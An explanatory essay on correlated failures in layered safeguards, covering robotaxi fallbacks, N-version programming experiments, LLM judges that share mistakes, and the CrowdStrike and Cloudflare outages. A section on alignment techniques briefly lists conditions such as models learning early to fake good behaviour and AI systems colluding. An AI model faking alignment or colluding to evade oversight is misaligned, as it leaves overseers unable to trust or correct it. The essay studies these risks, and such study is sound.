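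Cruise spent about three weeks searching its driving records and running simulations to find out how often the problem could recur. It estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury would happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. It recalled the software on all 950 affected vehicles and wrote an update that would have kept the car still on 2 October. Like Waymo's changes after the blackout, the update fixed a specific failure that had already happened.

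### What "minimal risk" leaves out

A self-driving car that cannot continue its trip tries to reach what engineers call a minimal risk condition. The term comes from the SAE J3016 standard, and Koopman considers it misleading. The standard requires only a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash, not the lowest possible risk. The Cruise car had already stopped, and it injured the woman further by moving to a place that its software rated as better.

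Koopman argues that after a collision, a car should know where every vulnerable person nearby is, including anyone underneath it, before it moves. It should also wait briefly for a remote helper. Koopman (2024) concludes in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* that waiting for a helper's confirmation could have prevented the dragging. He suspects that public criticism influenced the design. Robotaxis had repeatedly held up traffic in San Francisco, and in August 2023 a line of stationary Cruise cars had clogged streets in the North Beach district. Such criticism gives a company a reason to get its cars out of the way quickly.

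Smith objects to the term for a different reason. For four years he has argued that the standard should set a minimum for what counts as a minimal risk condition. If a car waits for help in a live traffic lane in a way that a human driver would not, he thinks it should arguably be moved from level 4, where the car can deal with its own failures, to level 3, where a person must be ready to take over.

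Waiting for a human burdens the helpers much less after crashes than at dark traffic signals, so the lessons of the two incidents conflict less than they seem to. Crashes are rare and scattered. In an independent study covered in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles. At that rate, a fleet driving a million miles a day would add one or two requests a day by waiting for a helper after each crash, or somewhat more if it also asked after minor bumps. Dark signals can produce hundreds of requests in an hour. A company could therefore make its cars wait after every collision and still let them cross most dark intersections unaided.

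### Planning the fallback before it is needed

Robotics researchers usually assumed that a safe fallback, such as braking or handing control to a person, would always be available. In *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) argued that designers should develop the fallback together with the monitor that triggers it, and should certify that the fallback creates no new hazards. They give the example of a delivery drone that can no longer recognise obstacles, for which landing would be unsafe above a busy road.

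Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, turned this into a working method. MPC stands for model predictive control, in which a robot plans several steps ahead, takes the first step and then plans again. Before the robot is used, its designers identify a recovery set, a group of situations in which it can remain safe without the sensors that might fail. For the drone, this could be standing on the ground away from the road. The robot then repeats the following steps:

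1. It makes a normal plan for its task, and a fallback plan that would bring it into the recovery set using only the sensors that designers trust to keep working.
2. It accepts only a pair of plans that begin with the same action, so taking that action cannot cut off the escape route.
3. It takes the action and checks an anomaly detector.
4. If the detector raises an alarm, the robot follows the last fallback plan. Otherwise it plans again.

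Keeping a fallback within reach changes how the robot behaves even when nothing is wrong. In one simulation, a drone had to cross a road that was unsafe to land on. It slowed down on the near side, where it could still land, and crossed only after it found a route that kept a landing place within reach. A second drone, which looked for a fallback only after its vision failed, came down in the unsafe area.

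The method also needs a threshold for the alarm. Sinha and colleagues recorded trial runs in which the vision system failed, and noted the anomaly score at the moment of each failure. They then set the threshold low enough to catch nearly all of those scores. If N of the trial runs contain a failure, and the designers set the threshold to miss a share δ of such failures, the probability of missing the next one is at most

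δ + 1/(N + 1),

provided that the robot is used in the same range of conditions as in the trials. To hold this limit to 5% without an alarm that always goes off, the designers need at least 20 recorded failures. For a limit of 0.1%, they need at least 1,000.

The researchers tested the whole method on a simulated aircraft that used a camera to steer along a runway. Its vision system had learned from 40,000 images, all taken on clear mornings, but the tests included rain, snow and darkness. The fallback was to brake to a stop. After 100 trial runs to set the threshold, they ran 900 tests. With the permitted risk set at 10%, the aircraft never left the runway. In more than 80% of the runs where the fallback triggered, the aircraft would have failed without it.

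These results are good, but the trial runs included the same kinds of bad weather as the tests. The people who set the alarm had already encountered snow, even though it was new to the vision system. The more conditions differ from the trials, the looser the limit on misses becomes, and for a complete surprise it may be meaningless. The aircraft also could not resume its journey after stopping, which would be a serious drawback in a city with hundreds of robotaxis.

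Even so, the method would rule out some of the mistakes in the two San Francisco cases. A fallback plan could not depend on the object tracking that had just failed, as the Cruise car's choice did. And a car that had to keep a safe stopping place within reach would not enter an intersection unless it could also clear it. The method would be much harder to apply in city traffic than on an empty runway, because the recovery set has to remain safe while pedestrians and other drivers move around the car.

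### Driving on into a closed freeway lane

A fallback only helps if something triggers it, and Waymo's cars may not have triggered theirs when they met construction zones on freeways. Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, reports that three cars entered an active closure on US Route 101, south of San Francisco, on 5 November 2026. In a separate incident, another tried to get around Highway Patrol cars holding back traffic. On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, and the company then paused driverless freeway rides everywhere else. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries.

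Waymo later issued two recalls, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, puts the number of vehicles at 4,488, while The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a report of 3,871. By The Machine Record's summary, Waymo described the first problem as one in which a car may, in unusual circumstances, enter a closed freeway lane by mistake and keep driving in it.

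The cars kept driving, which suggests that they were not uncertain enough to stop or ask for help. If so, the case resembles CoinRun, where the agent stayed confident as it ran past the coin. But a car may instead have recognised the closure too late to leave it safely, or its software may have rated stopping on a freeway as more dangerous than continuing. It is impossible to tell which explanation is right without the cars' records of what they detected.

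By November, Waymo knew about the failure and had a specific safeguard against it, but the safeguard was not good enough. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes an earlier recall, issued after cars drove past signs showing that a ramp was closed. Waymo had paused freeway rides in May because of similar incidents, updated its software and resumed in late July. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that, according to the department, the new incidents occurred despite those corrections.

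The regulator eventually provided the fallback by banning Waymo's cars from every freeway in California. It could do this without having to diagnose the fault. The cars can still carry passengers on ordinary streets, though some trips are now longer. The ban will last until Waymo can show that its cars detect construction zones and emergency vehicles and respond to them safely.

### The cost of caution next to the crash record

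Incidents like these are a small part of robotaxi driving. Sataua reports Waymo's own figures for more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Waymo's cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in similar conditions, and 95% fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or death.

The independent study, by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, covered about 50 million miles. It found that human drivers had 4.06 crashes per million miles, compared with 1.28 for Waymo, a difference of about 139 crashes over the whole distance. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports that Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco.

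Caution is probably one reason for this record, although neither comparison separates its effect from that of better sensors or faster reactions. If caution prevents even a modest share of those crashes, it is worth an evening of blocked streets, and Waymo would be wrong to respond by making its cars take more risks in general. Much of the disruption was also avoidable, since more helpers or an earlier alert would have shortened the waits without making any car less careful.

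Crash rates still leave out harm that happens without a crash, such as when a stationary car delays an ambulance by 40 minutes. They are also a poor guide to rare failures. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's software and vehicles change constantly, so it is hard to draw firm conclusions from miles driven by earlier versions. At the rate Cruise estimated, a failure would occur between about 3 and 27 times in 270 million miles, and a company might replace its software several times before seeing the first one.

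## Independently written programs that failed on the same inputs

The benefit of defence in depth depends on whether the layers fail independently. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives the example of ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. All ten would fail together once in ten billion times if their failures were independent, but 10% of the time if they always failed in the same situations. Real safeguards usually fall somewhere in between. Some of the best evidence about where they fall comes from software engineering, because researchers can run many versions of a program on the same inputs and count how often they fail together.

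### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

In N-version programming, several teams separately write a program to the same specification. The versions run side by side, and the system uses the answer that most of them give. This can protect against mistakes that nobody predicted, but only if most versions are right on any given input.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system. Each program had to read simulated radar echoes, check 15 conditions, most of them geometric, and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with one another.

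Each program first had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not filter out mistakes the programs had in common. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had been through several million tests. They estimated that a million inputs might represent about twenty years of real use.

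The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. Even the worst failed on only 9,656 inputs, or just under 1%. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs:

| Programs that failed on the same input | Number of inputs |
|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |

Some shared failures would occur by chance. If program i has failure rate pᵢ and the programs fail independently, the probability that none fails on a given input, P₀, is the product of all the terms (1 − pᵢ). The probability that exactly one fails, P₁, is P₀ times the sum of all the terms pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ). The probability that two or more fail is 1 − P₀ − P₁. For a million inputs, Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) puts the expected number of shared failures at 127, about a tenth of the actual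 number.

Knight and Leveson measured the gap with the statistic

z = (K − nP) / √(nP(1 − P)),

where n is the number of inputs and K is the number on which two or more programs failed. If the programs had failed independently, z would have exceeded 2.33 only 1% of the time. It was 100.51.

### The mistakes they had in common

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the programs, and about half involved more than one program. Some of the others were slips any programmer might make, such as typing the wrong array index. The shared faults were usually subtler. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. This is correct in exact arithmetic, but the programs compared numbers with limited precision, so it gave wrong answers in borderline cases.

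Another shared fault was in checking whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer forgot one of these cases. The fault made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did.

Knight and Leveson did not think the specification had caused these mistakes, since an earlier experiment had exposed its ambiguities. The students' backgrounds didn't explain them either. In the preliminary analysis, every shared fault involved programs from both universities, and the most experienced real-time programmer's version shared several faults with others. When asked which parts of the task were hardest, the students gave surprisingly similar answers.

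Programs can also fail together because of unrelated faults, as Bishop (1995) explains in *Review of Software Design Diversity*. Suppose a program outputs "yes" if any of several conditions is true. A mistake in one condition doesn't change the output when another is true. If two programs independently get one condition wrong 1% of the time, and the others are all false 10% of the time, each program gives the wrong output 0.1% of the time. If those failures were independent, the programs would fail together once in a million times. They actually fail together once in 100,000 times (10% of 1% of 1%), because both mistakes affect the output only in the same 10% of cases. The anti-missile program used many such "or" conditions, so Bishop thinks it may have been close to a worst case.

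### The reply from defenders of the method

Algirdas Avizienis, one of the inventors of N-version programming, and several of his former students objected to the experiment. Their objections, which Knight and Leveson quote in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, were that the student programmers had worked casually on a small problem, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. In the critics' own experiment at UCLA, teams wrote a flight-control program in six languages, and only one pair of the 82 faults found before acceptance was identical.

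Knight and Leveson replied that their programs had failed less often than those in the critics' experiments for which failure rates were available. The UCLA study had counted identical faults but had not tested whether failures were independent, even though different faults can make programs fail on the same input. Knight and Leveson also argued that the UCLA specification had prescribed so much of the design that the programs had little room to differ. A later NASA experiment with 20 programs, in which one of the critics took part, also rejected independence.

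The critics had a better case about quality. Bishop reports that later experiments, with more testing and better procedures for correcting the specification, produced fewer shared faults. But this supports careful development in general as much as it supports writing several versions. Knight and Leveson had shown that engineers could not calculate a system's reliability by assuming independence, but they did not claim that voting was useless, as some readers assumed.

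### What a second opinion is still worth

In the 1986 experiment, majority voting cut the average failure rate from about 0.07% of inputs for single programs to about 0.004% for groups of three. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini warn in *Modelling software design diversity* (2001) that these are only averages, and that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs. In the other experiments Bishop reviews, groups of three failed about 4 times less often than single programs in the NASA study and at least 13 times less often in a flight-control study with fewer shared faults.

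Disagreement can also serve as an alarm. According to Knight and Leveson, Swedish railways used two separately written programs for signalling around Gothenburg and turned the signals red if the results differed. Such a pair is unsafe only when both programs are wrong in the same way. Bishop calculates that if each program has a 50% chance of being fault-free, the chance that at least two of three are fault-free is 50%, but the chance that at least one of two is fault-free is 75%. The pair is therefore safer if stopping is safe. But it has to stop whenever either program makes a mistake, while a group of three can often continue.

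Writing several versions costs more, and keeping the teams apart can make mistakes in the requirements harder to catch. Airbus used separately written software in its A320, A330 and A340 aircraft. Littlewood and colleagues explain that Boeing decided against it for the 777 because it would have restricted communication between software and system engineers. That communication was an important defence against such mistakes, which would have affected every version.

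### Why separate teams are not enough

Knight and Leveson's calculation treated every input as equally likely to make a given program fail. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, dropped that assumption. As Littlewood and colleagues explain the model, the difficulty of an input x, written θ(x), is the probability that a program picked at random from all those a team might write would fail on x.

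Suppose two teams work so separately that, on any particular input, one program's failure gives no information about whether the other will fail. The probability that both fail on x is then θ(x)². Averaged over all the inputs that occur in use, this becomes

P(both fail) = (E[θ])² + Var(θ),

where E[θ] is the average difficulty and Var(θ) is its variance. The squared average is the answer that multiplying the two failure rates would give. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally difficult. When one program fails, the input is probably a hard one, so the other program is more likely than usual to fail too.

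The same reasoning applies to safeguards. Suppose nine in ten failures are familiar and one in ten is novel, and each of two layers misses 1% of the familiar failures and 91% of the novel ones:

| | Familiar failures | Novel failures | All failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all failures | 90% | 10% | 100% |
| Missed by each layer | 1% | 91% | 10% |
| Missed by both layers | 0.01% | 82.8% | 8.3% |

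Each layer misses 10% of failures overall, and the two together miss about 8.3%. That is the 1% expected if they missed failures independently, plus the variance in the miss rate across failures, which is about 7.3%. A third layer of the same kind would reduce the figure only to 7.5%, and ten layers would still miss 3.9%. If the designers tested the pair only on familiar failures, they would see it miss one in 10,000 and could easily conclude that two layers were enough.

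The example is invented, but the model is optimistic in assuming that the teams have no influence on each other's mistakes, since real teams may use the same textbooks or misread the same specification. The model is also hard to apply to a particular system, because measuring θ would require many independently written programs.

Engineers can instead test the whole combination, but this is slow when failures are rare. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that engineers need about 4,600 uses without a failure to be 99% confident that a system fails no more than once in 1,000 uses. A limit of one failure in a million uses would require about 4.6 million. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* concludes that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the reliability levels that life-critical software requires.

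A second layer helps much more if it has difficulty with different failures than the first does. In *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, Littlewood and Miller extended the model to programs written by different methods. Their version replaces the variance with the covariance of the two methods' difficulties, which can be negative. Suppose the second layer misses 11% of familiar failures but only 1% of novel ones. It still misses 10% overall, but the two layers together miss only 0.19%, less than if they failed independently.

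Two programs sometimes have faults that never make both fail on the same input. Bishop describes two reactor-protection programs with faults in similar functions. One fault could only produce a wrong 1 and the other only a wrong 0, so the two functions could never be wrong at the same time. But designers cannot easily plan for this with unforeseen failures, because they don't know in advance which layer will handle those failures poorly.

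### Holes that line up

The psychologist James Reason's Swiss cheese model is a popular way to picture defence in depth. Each safeguard is a slice of cheese, and its holes are the conditions in which it fails. An accident happens when the holes in all the slices line up. The model shows that no slice has to be perfect, and that an accident usually needs several failures.

The Swiss cheese model leaves out how likely the holes are to line up. A reader can easily imagine them scattered at random, which assumes independence. In a common-cause failure, something puts holes in the same place in several slices. It may be a physical event, like the vibration that Knight and Leveson say disabled all three parts of a triply redundant aircraft system and caused a crash, or a shared resource, like the remote helpers that Waymo's cars all needed during the San Francisco blackout. Programs written to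 one specification can also inherit its omissions. In the Eckhardt and Lee model, the holes can line up without any of these causes, because some inputs are harder than others.

The picture also leaves out that adding a slice can make people less careful about the others. Some supporters of N-version programming argued that voting among the versions would make it safe to test each one less. Knight and Leveson cite one suggestion that hobbyists could supply the programs by mail order.

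Engineers try to prevent common-cause failures by using layers of protection that work on different principles. A nuclear plant may have control rods, borated water and a concrete containment building, and a mistake in the shutdown software does not weaken the containment building. Bishop recommends this kind of diversity where possible, because several programs may all correctly implement the same wrong requirement.

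### AI coding agents repeat the experiment

AI models have made it easy to write many versions of a program. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave Knight and Leveson's specification to AI coding agents from several companies and had them write programs for it in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. On a million inputs, 27 of these 48 programs never failed, but two or more of the others failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected by chance.

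Many of the agents made the same geometric mistake. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them. Even among the 146 pairs of programs that were in different languages and both failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

Voting reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, which Ron and colleagues consider strong evidence for the method. Much of the reduction came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times, more than all the others combined. Without that program, the average would have been about 173 failures before voting. The worst groups of three still failed 419 times, because voting cannot correct a mistake that most of the group makes.

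Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested 12 language models on 224 programming problems. A single program was fully correct 88% of the time, and a vote among five programs was correct 91% of the time. This gain was 44% of what independent failures would have given, and the share fell to 24% when all five programs came from the same model. Changing the prompt barely helped.

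Failures overlapped even more on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size. This fits the Eckhardt and Lee model, in which hard inputs cause most of the shared failures. It also suggests that extra versions protect less against unusual situations.

### Language models that agree on wrong answers

Developers also use language models to check other models' work, so it matters whether the checker makes the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models in another set of 349 also agreed much more often than chance.

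Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade the others, it overrated the less accurate ones because it marked wrong answers correct when they matched its own.

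Adding more judges does little to solve this. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.391 between the errors of nine AI judges. If k judges have an average correlation of ρ, they provide about as much evidence as

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent judges, which here comes to 2.18. Even an unlimited number of judges with the same correlation would be worth only about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item in the whole test. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were worth 3.51 independent ones, and varying the model family, prompt or training seed did not remove the shared errors.

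A vote among several models can even be less accurate than the best of them. On questions about Colombian law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time and the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

But a dissenting answer could still serve as a warning, because the vote was wrong on 15.7% of the questions and all 15 models were wrong on only 1.6%. An alarm that went off whenever any model disagreed would have caught at least 89% of the wrong votes. It would also have gone off for many correct votes, and someone would have had to check every alarm.

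These studies used exam questions and grading tasks, so they do not show how often two safety monitors would miss the same dangerous action. Still, the results are good reason for developers to measure that overlap before counting a second model as a separate layer of defense.

### Alignment techniques with the same weaknesses

Dung and Mai looked for shared weaknesses among methods of training or designing AI systems to behave safely. They considered seven techniques and seven conditions that might make a technique fail, and judged each combination from the existing literature. Five of the techniques are:

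- human feedback, in which people rate a model's outputs and training favours the kind they rate highly
- AI feedback, in which another model does the rating according to written principles
- weak-to-strong training, in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model
- debate, in which two AI systems argue and a person picks the winner
- representation engineering, in which researchers find and alter the internal activity linked to a concept such as honesty.

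The table gives their judgements about whether each condition could make these techniques fail.

| Condition | Human feedback | AI feedback and weak-to-strong | Debate | Representation engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers will not accept high costs | No | No | Unclear | No |
| Capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Models learn early to fake good behaviour | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
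| AI systems collude | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Narrow training causes broad misbehaviour | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Judging work is about as hard as doing it | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Safe behaviour in training does not carry over | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training take few resources and are easy to combine, but they share five of the seven weaknesses. Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better. The only weakness they clearly share is the last one, in which a model behaves well in training but dangerously in new situations. The CoinRun agent's failure was a harmless example of this. So even the best combination in the table can still fail in the situations designers are least able to foresee.

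The other two techniques have fewer of these weaknesses but bigger practical drawbacks. In iterated amplification, a person breaks hard tasks into parts that weaker AI systems can do, and a stronger system then learns from the results. Scientist AI is a proposed system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own. Dung and Mai consider it the only one of the seven techniques safe from the last condition, but they expect it to be much less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future.

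Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it rests on judgement rather than measurement. A "yes" in their table means only that failure has a non-negligible chance, so the table can't be used to calculate a joint failure rate. They also left out monitoring and other safeguards that limit the harm a badly trained model can do. Still, their main recommendation agrees with the mathematics of diverse programs. They would often prioritize a technique that fails in different conditions from the others, even over a more reliable one that shares the others' weaknesses.

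## Two faulty updates that spread before anyone could stop them

Large software companies change their products many times a day, and any change may contain a mistake that nobody foresaw. They run several checks on a change before it reaches customers, but the checks can share a weakness, just as separately written programs can. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a file that had passed several checks that all had the same gap, and it crashed about 8.5 million computers. In November 2025 Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic between websites and their visitors, sent all its machines a file that was too large for its software.

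### Twenty-one fields and twenty values

CrowdStrike's product, Falcon, puts a program called a sensor on each customer's computer to look for signs of attack. On Windows, part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where one bad memory access can crash the machine.

The company updated the sensor in two ways. It released new code first to its own staff, then to early adopters and finally to everyone, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. It sent out descriptions of new attack techniques, called Rapid Response Content, much faster. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), these descriptions had passed automatic checks but did not go out in stages, and customers could not hold them back.

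In February 2024 CrowdStrike released a sensor that could look for attacks through named pipes, which Windows programs use to exchange data. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the definition for these detection rules had 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values. The mismatch did no harm for nearly five months because every rule had a wildcard in the last field, so the sensor never read the missing value. On 19 July CrowdStrike released two new rules, one of which had a non-wildcard criterion in that field. The sensor tried to read the 21st entry in a list of 20, reached an invalid memory address, and crashed Windows.

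CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, 78 minutes later. Any Windows machine that had a recent sensor and was online in that time could receive it. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update affected 8.5 million machines. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many of the affected machines belonged to organisations that run critical services.

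Withdrawing the file protected machines that had not yet received it, but machines that had already saved it to disk still needed repair. GeekWire reported that the fix was to start a machine in safe mode, which loads only the essential parts of Windows, and delete the file. By 29 July, ten days later, about 99% of the Windows sensors were back online.

### What each layer missed

CrowdStrike's two reports describe six layers that could have stopped the file, and a seventh that did not exist for this kind of update.

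| Layer | Why the fault got through |
|---|---|
| Building the sensor | No check compared the number of fields with the number of values |
| Automated tests | All the test rules had a wildcard in the 21st field |
| Stress test | The test rule matched any value |
| Earlier releases | The four rules released in March and April also had wildcards there |
| Validator, which checks each new file | It worked on the basis that the sensor would supply 21 values |
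| The sensor itself | It did not check that an entry existed before reading it, and could not recover from the error |
| Staged rollout | CrowdStrike did not use it for Rapid Response Content |

None of the tests, the stress test or the earlier releases involved a sensor reading the 21st value. The validator could not catch the problem, because it checked new files against the 21 fields in the definition, not against the 20 values that the sensor supplied. Yet CrowdStrike gave the stress test, its trust in the validator and the earlier successes as its reasons for releasing the new rules, although all three had the same gap.

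Checking the length of the list before reading from it would have prevented the crash, and CrowdStrike added that check on 25 July. But the check guards against only one kind of programming error, whereas a staged rollout would have limited the damage from almost any fault that quickly crashed machines.

### Releasing a change in stages

Cloudflare already released its software in stages, though not its settings. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) describes the process, which works roughly like this:

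1. Before the release, the team responsible chooses measures of success and failure, such as the share of requests that end in an error. It also plans the stages and what to do if one fails.
2. The system gives the new version to a small group, starting with the company's own employees.
3. It waits and watches the measures. CrowdStrike, which now uses a similar process, calls this wait "bake-in time".
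4. If the measures stay within their limits, the system extends the release to a larger group and waits again. Cloudflare starts with customers who use its free service.
5. If a measure crosses its limit, the system stops the release and restores the previous version. It can also alert the team.

The last step is automatic rollback. It needs no diagnosis, since the system only has to detect that things got worse after the change.

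If CrowdStrike had first sent its file to a random 1% of the 8.5 million machines and stopped there, the file would have crashed only 85,000. If monitoring had missed the problem until the release reached 10%, it would have crashed 850,000. The wait between stages could have been short, because the sensor crashed the next time Windows notified it about a named pipe.

The monitoring system would have had to treat silence as a possible crash, because a crashed machine can't report that it has crashed. CrowdStrike says that the number of connected sensors normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so a monitor that watched only the total could have mistaken the loss of 85,000 machines in this example for ordinary variation. Monitoring the test group separately would have shown nearly every machine in it going silent.

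The first machines to receive an update also have to resemble the rest. The faulty file did not affect Mac or Linux machines, so a trial on those would have missed the problem. CrowdStrike now releases Rapid Response Content to successively larger groups, and customers can choose when and where to install it.

### A limit that stopped the traffic

Cloudflare's bot detector is a machine-learning model that scores how likely each request is to come from an automated program. The model relies on a file that lists its features, the characteristics of a request used to make a prediction. A database query generated a new file every five minutes, and Cloudflare quickly sent it to its whole network because people who run malicious bots change tactics fast.

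Cloudflare (2025) traced the outage of 18 November to a change in database permissions at 11:05 UTC. The change, intended to help make queries more secure and reliable, let users see descriptions of some underlying tables. The query used to build the feature file listed columns without specifying a database, so it began returning duplicates, and the number of features rose from about 60 to more than 200.

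The software reserved memory for the features in advance, and it limited them to 200 so that a file couldn't use too much. That limit was more than three times the normal number. The software correctly detected that the new file exceeded it, but the code had no way to carry on after that error. The program that handled customers' traffic crashed, and visitors saw error pages.

Whoever sets a limit must also decide what happens when something exceeds it. Here, that decision made a protective limit the immediate cause of the outage. The software could have rejected the file and kept using the previous one, which had worked minutes earlier.

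Cloudflare was also moving customers from an older version of the traffic software to a newer one, and the two versions failed differently. The newer version returned errors. The older one kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero, so customers who used the scores to block bots also blocked many human visitors. Customers on the older version who did not use the scores noticed nothing.

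### Why staff suspected an attack

At first, the network kept failing and recovering. Cloudflare was updating its database cluster one part at a time, and the query produced a bad file only when it ran on an updated part, so every five minutes the network could receive either a good file or a bad one. Once Cloudflare had updated the whole cluster, every file was bad and the network stayed down.

Cloudflare had released the database change gradually, but this did not limit how many customers it affected. If a quarter of the cluster had the change, there would have been about a 25% chance every five minutes of sending a bad file to the whole network, not just to a quarter of it. A staged rollout protects customers only if no later step combines the results and sends them to everyone.

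An internal error does not usually come and go like this, and Cloudflare had recently faced a series of very large denial-of-service attacks, which flood a network with traffic. Then its status page also went down. This was a coincidence, but because the page ran on another company's infrastructure, some staff suspected that an attacker was targeting both the page and Cloudflare's network.

An automated test detected the problem at 11:31, three minutes after the first customer errors in Cloudflare's timeline. ThousandEyes (2025), which monitors internet services from outside, also saw failures from about 11:30. But Cloudflare's engineers first investigated a storage service that was returning errors, and tried to relieve it by redirecting traffic and limiting accounts. By 13:37 they were confident that the bot file had triggered the outage. They stopped producing new files at 14:24 and had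 a good file in place worldwide by 14:30.

Detection took about three minutes and the main repair about three hours. (*Code Orange* puts the outage at about two hours and ten minutes, which does not match the post-mortem's timeline.) If Cloudflare had first tried each new file on a few machines, an automatic rollback could have removed the bad files while the engineers were still diagnosing the problem.

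Cloudflare's use of its own products made the outage worse. The customer dashboard's login page relied on Turnstile, a Cloudflare tool that checks whether a visitor is human. Turnstile had stopped working, so most customers could not log in to change their settings. After the network recovered, a backlog of login attempts overwhelmed the dashboard for most of another hour. The queue of robotaxi requests in San Francisco could similarly outlast the surge that caused it. Cloudflare's own security systems also kept some engineers from using the tools they needed.

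### Keeping the last good file

A machine can also protect itself from a bad update without waiting for a central system to notice. With a last-good-configuration fallback, it does the following:

1. It keeps the settings it is using when a new file arrives.
2. It checks that it can read the new file and that the contents are within its limits.
3. If the file passes, the machine starts using it but keeps a copy of the old one.
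4. If the file fails, the machine reports the error and carries on with the old one.
5. If it has no usable old file, perhaps because it has just been installed, it falls back on a default that its designers chose in advance.

In November this would probably have spared nearly all of Cloudflare's customers. The company says that at worst it would have lost the latest adjustments to its bot detection. An old file becomes less useful as bots change, but it should be good enough for a few hours.

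The same steps would not have been enough for CrowdStrike, because a check when a file arrives protects only against faults that show up at that point. CrowdStrike's file passed the validator and loaded normally, and the machine crashed only when the sensor used the new rule. To recover, the sensor would have needed to record that the machine had crashed soon after an update, and return to the older file when the machine restarted.

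The default in the last step can be to fail open, which lets traffic through without the usual check, or to fail closed, which blocks the traffic. Failing open is usually better for bot detection, because most website owners would rather admit some bots than turn everyone away.

For login checks, failing closed is usually better. During the November outage, Cloudflare's Access service, which controls who can enter its customers' private applications, could not verify most users. It blocked all of those users with an error page, which was inconvenient but better than letting everyone in.

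Failing open can also cause problems that outlast the outage. A company that stayed online by sending its traffic around Cloudflare also lost Cloudflare's filtering of attacks. Krebs on Security (2025) listed questions for affected organisations, including who had approved emergency routing changes and whether temporary workarounds had become permanent.

### A second outage 17 days later

On 5 December, Cloudflare was trying to protect its customers from a newly disclosed flaw in React, a popular framework for building websites. TechInformed reported that the flaw let attackers run their own code on a server without logging in, and that the React team had rated its severity 10.0, the highest possible score.

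Cloudflare (2025) explained that its engineers made two changes. The first let its firewall examine up to 1 megabyte of each request instead of 128 kilobytes, and they released it gradually. An internal testing tool could not handle the larger size, and they didn't need it at the time, so their second change was to turn it off. They did this through a system that changes settings across the whole network within seconds.

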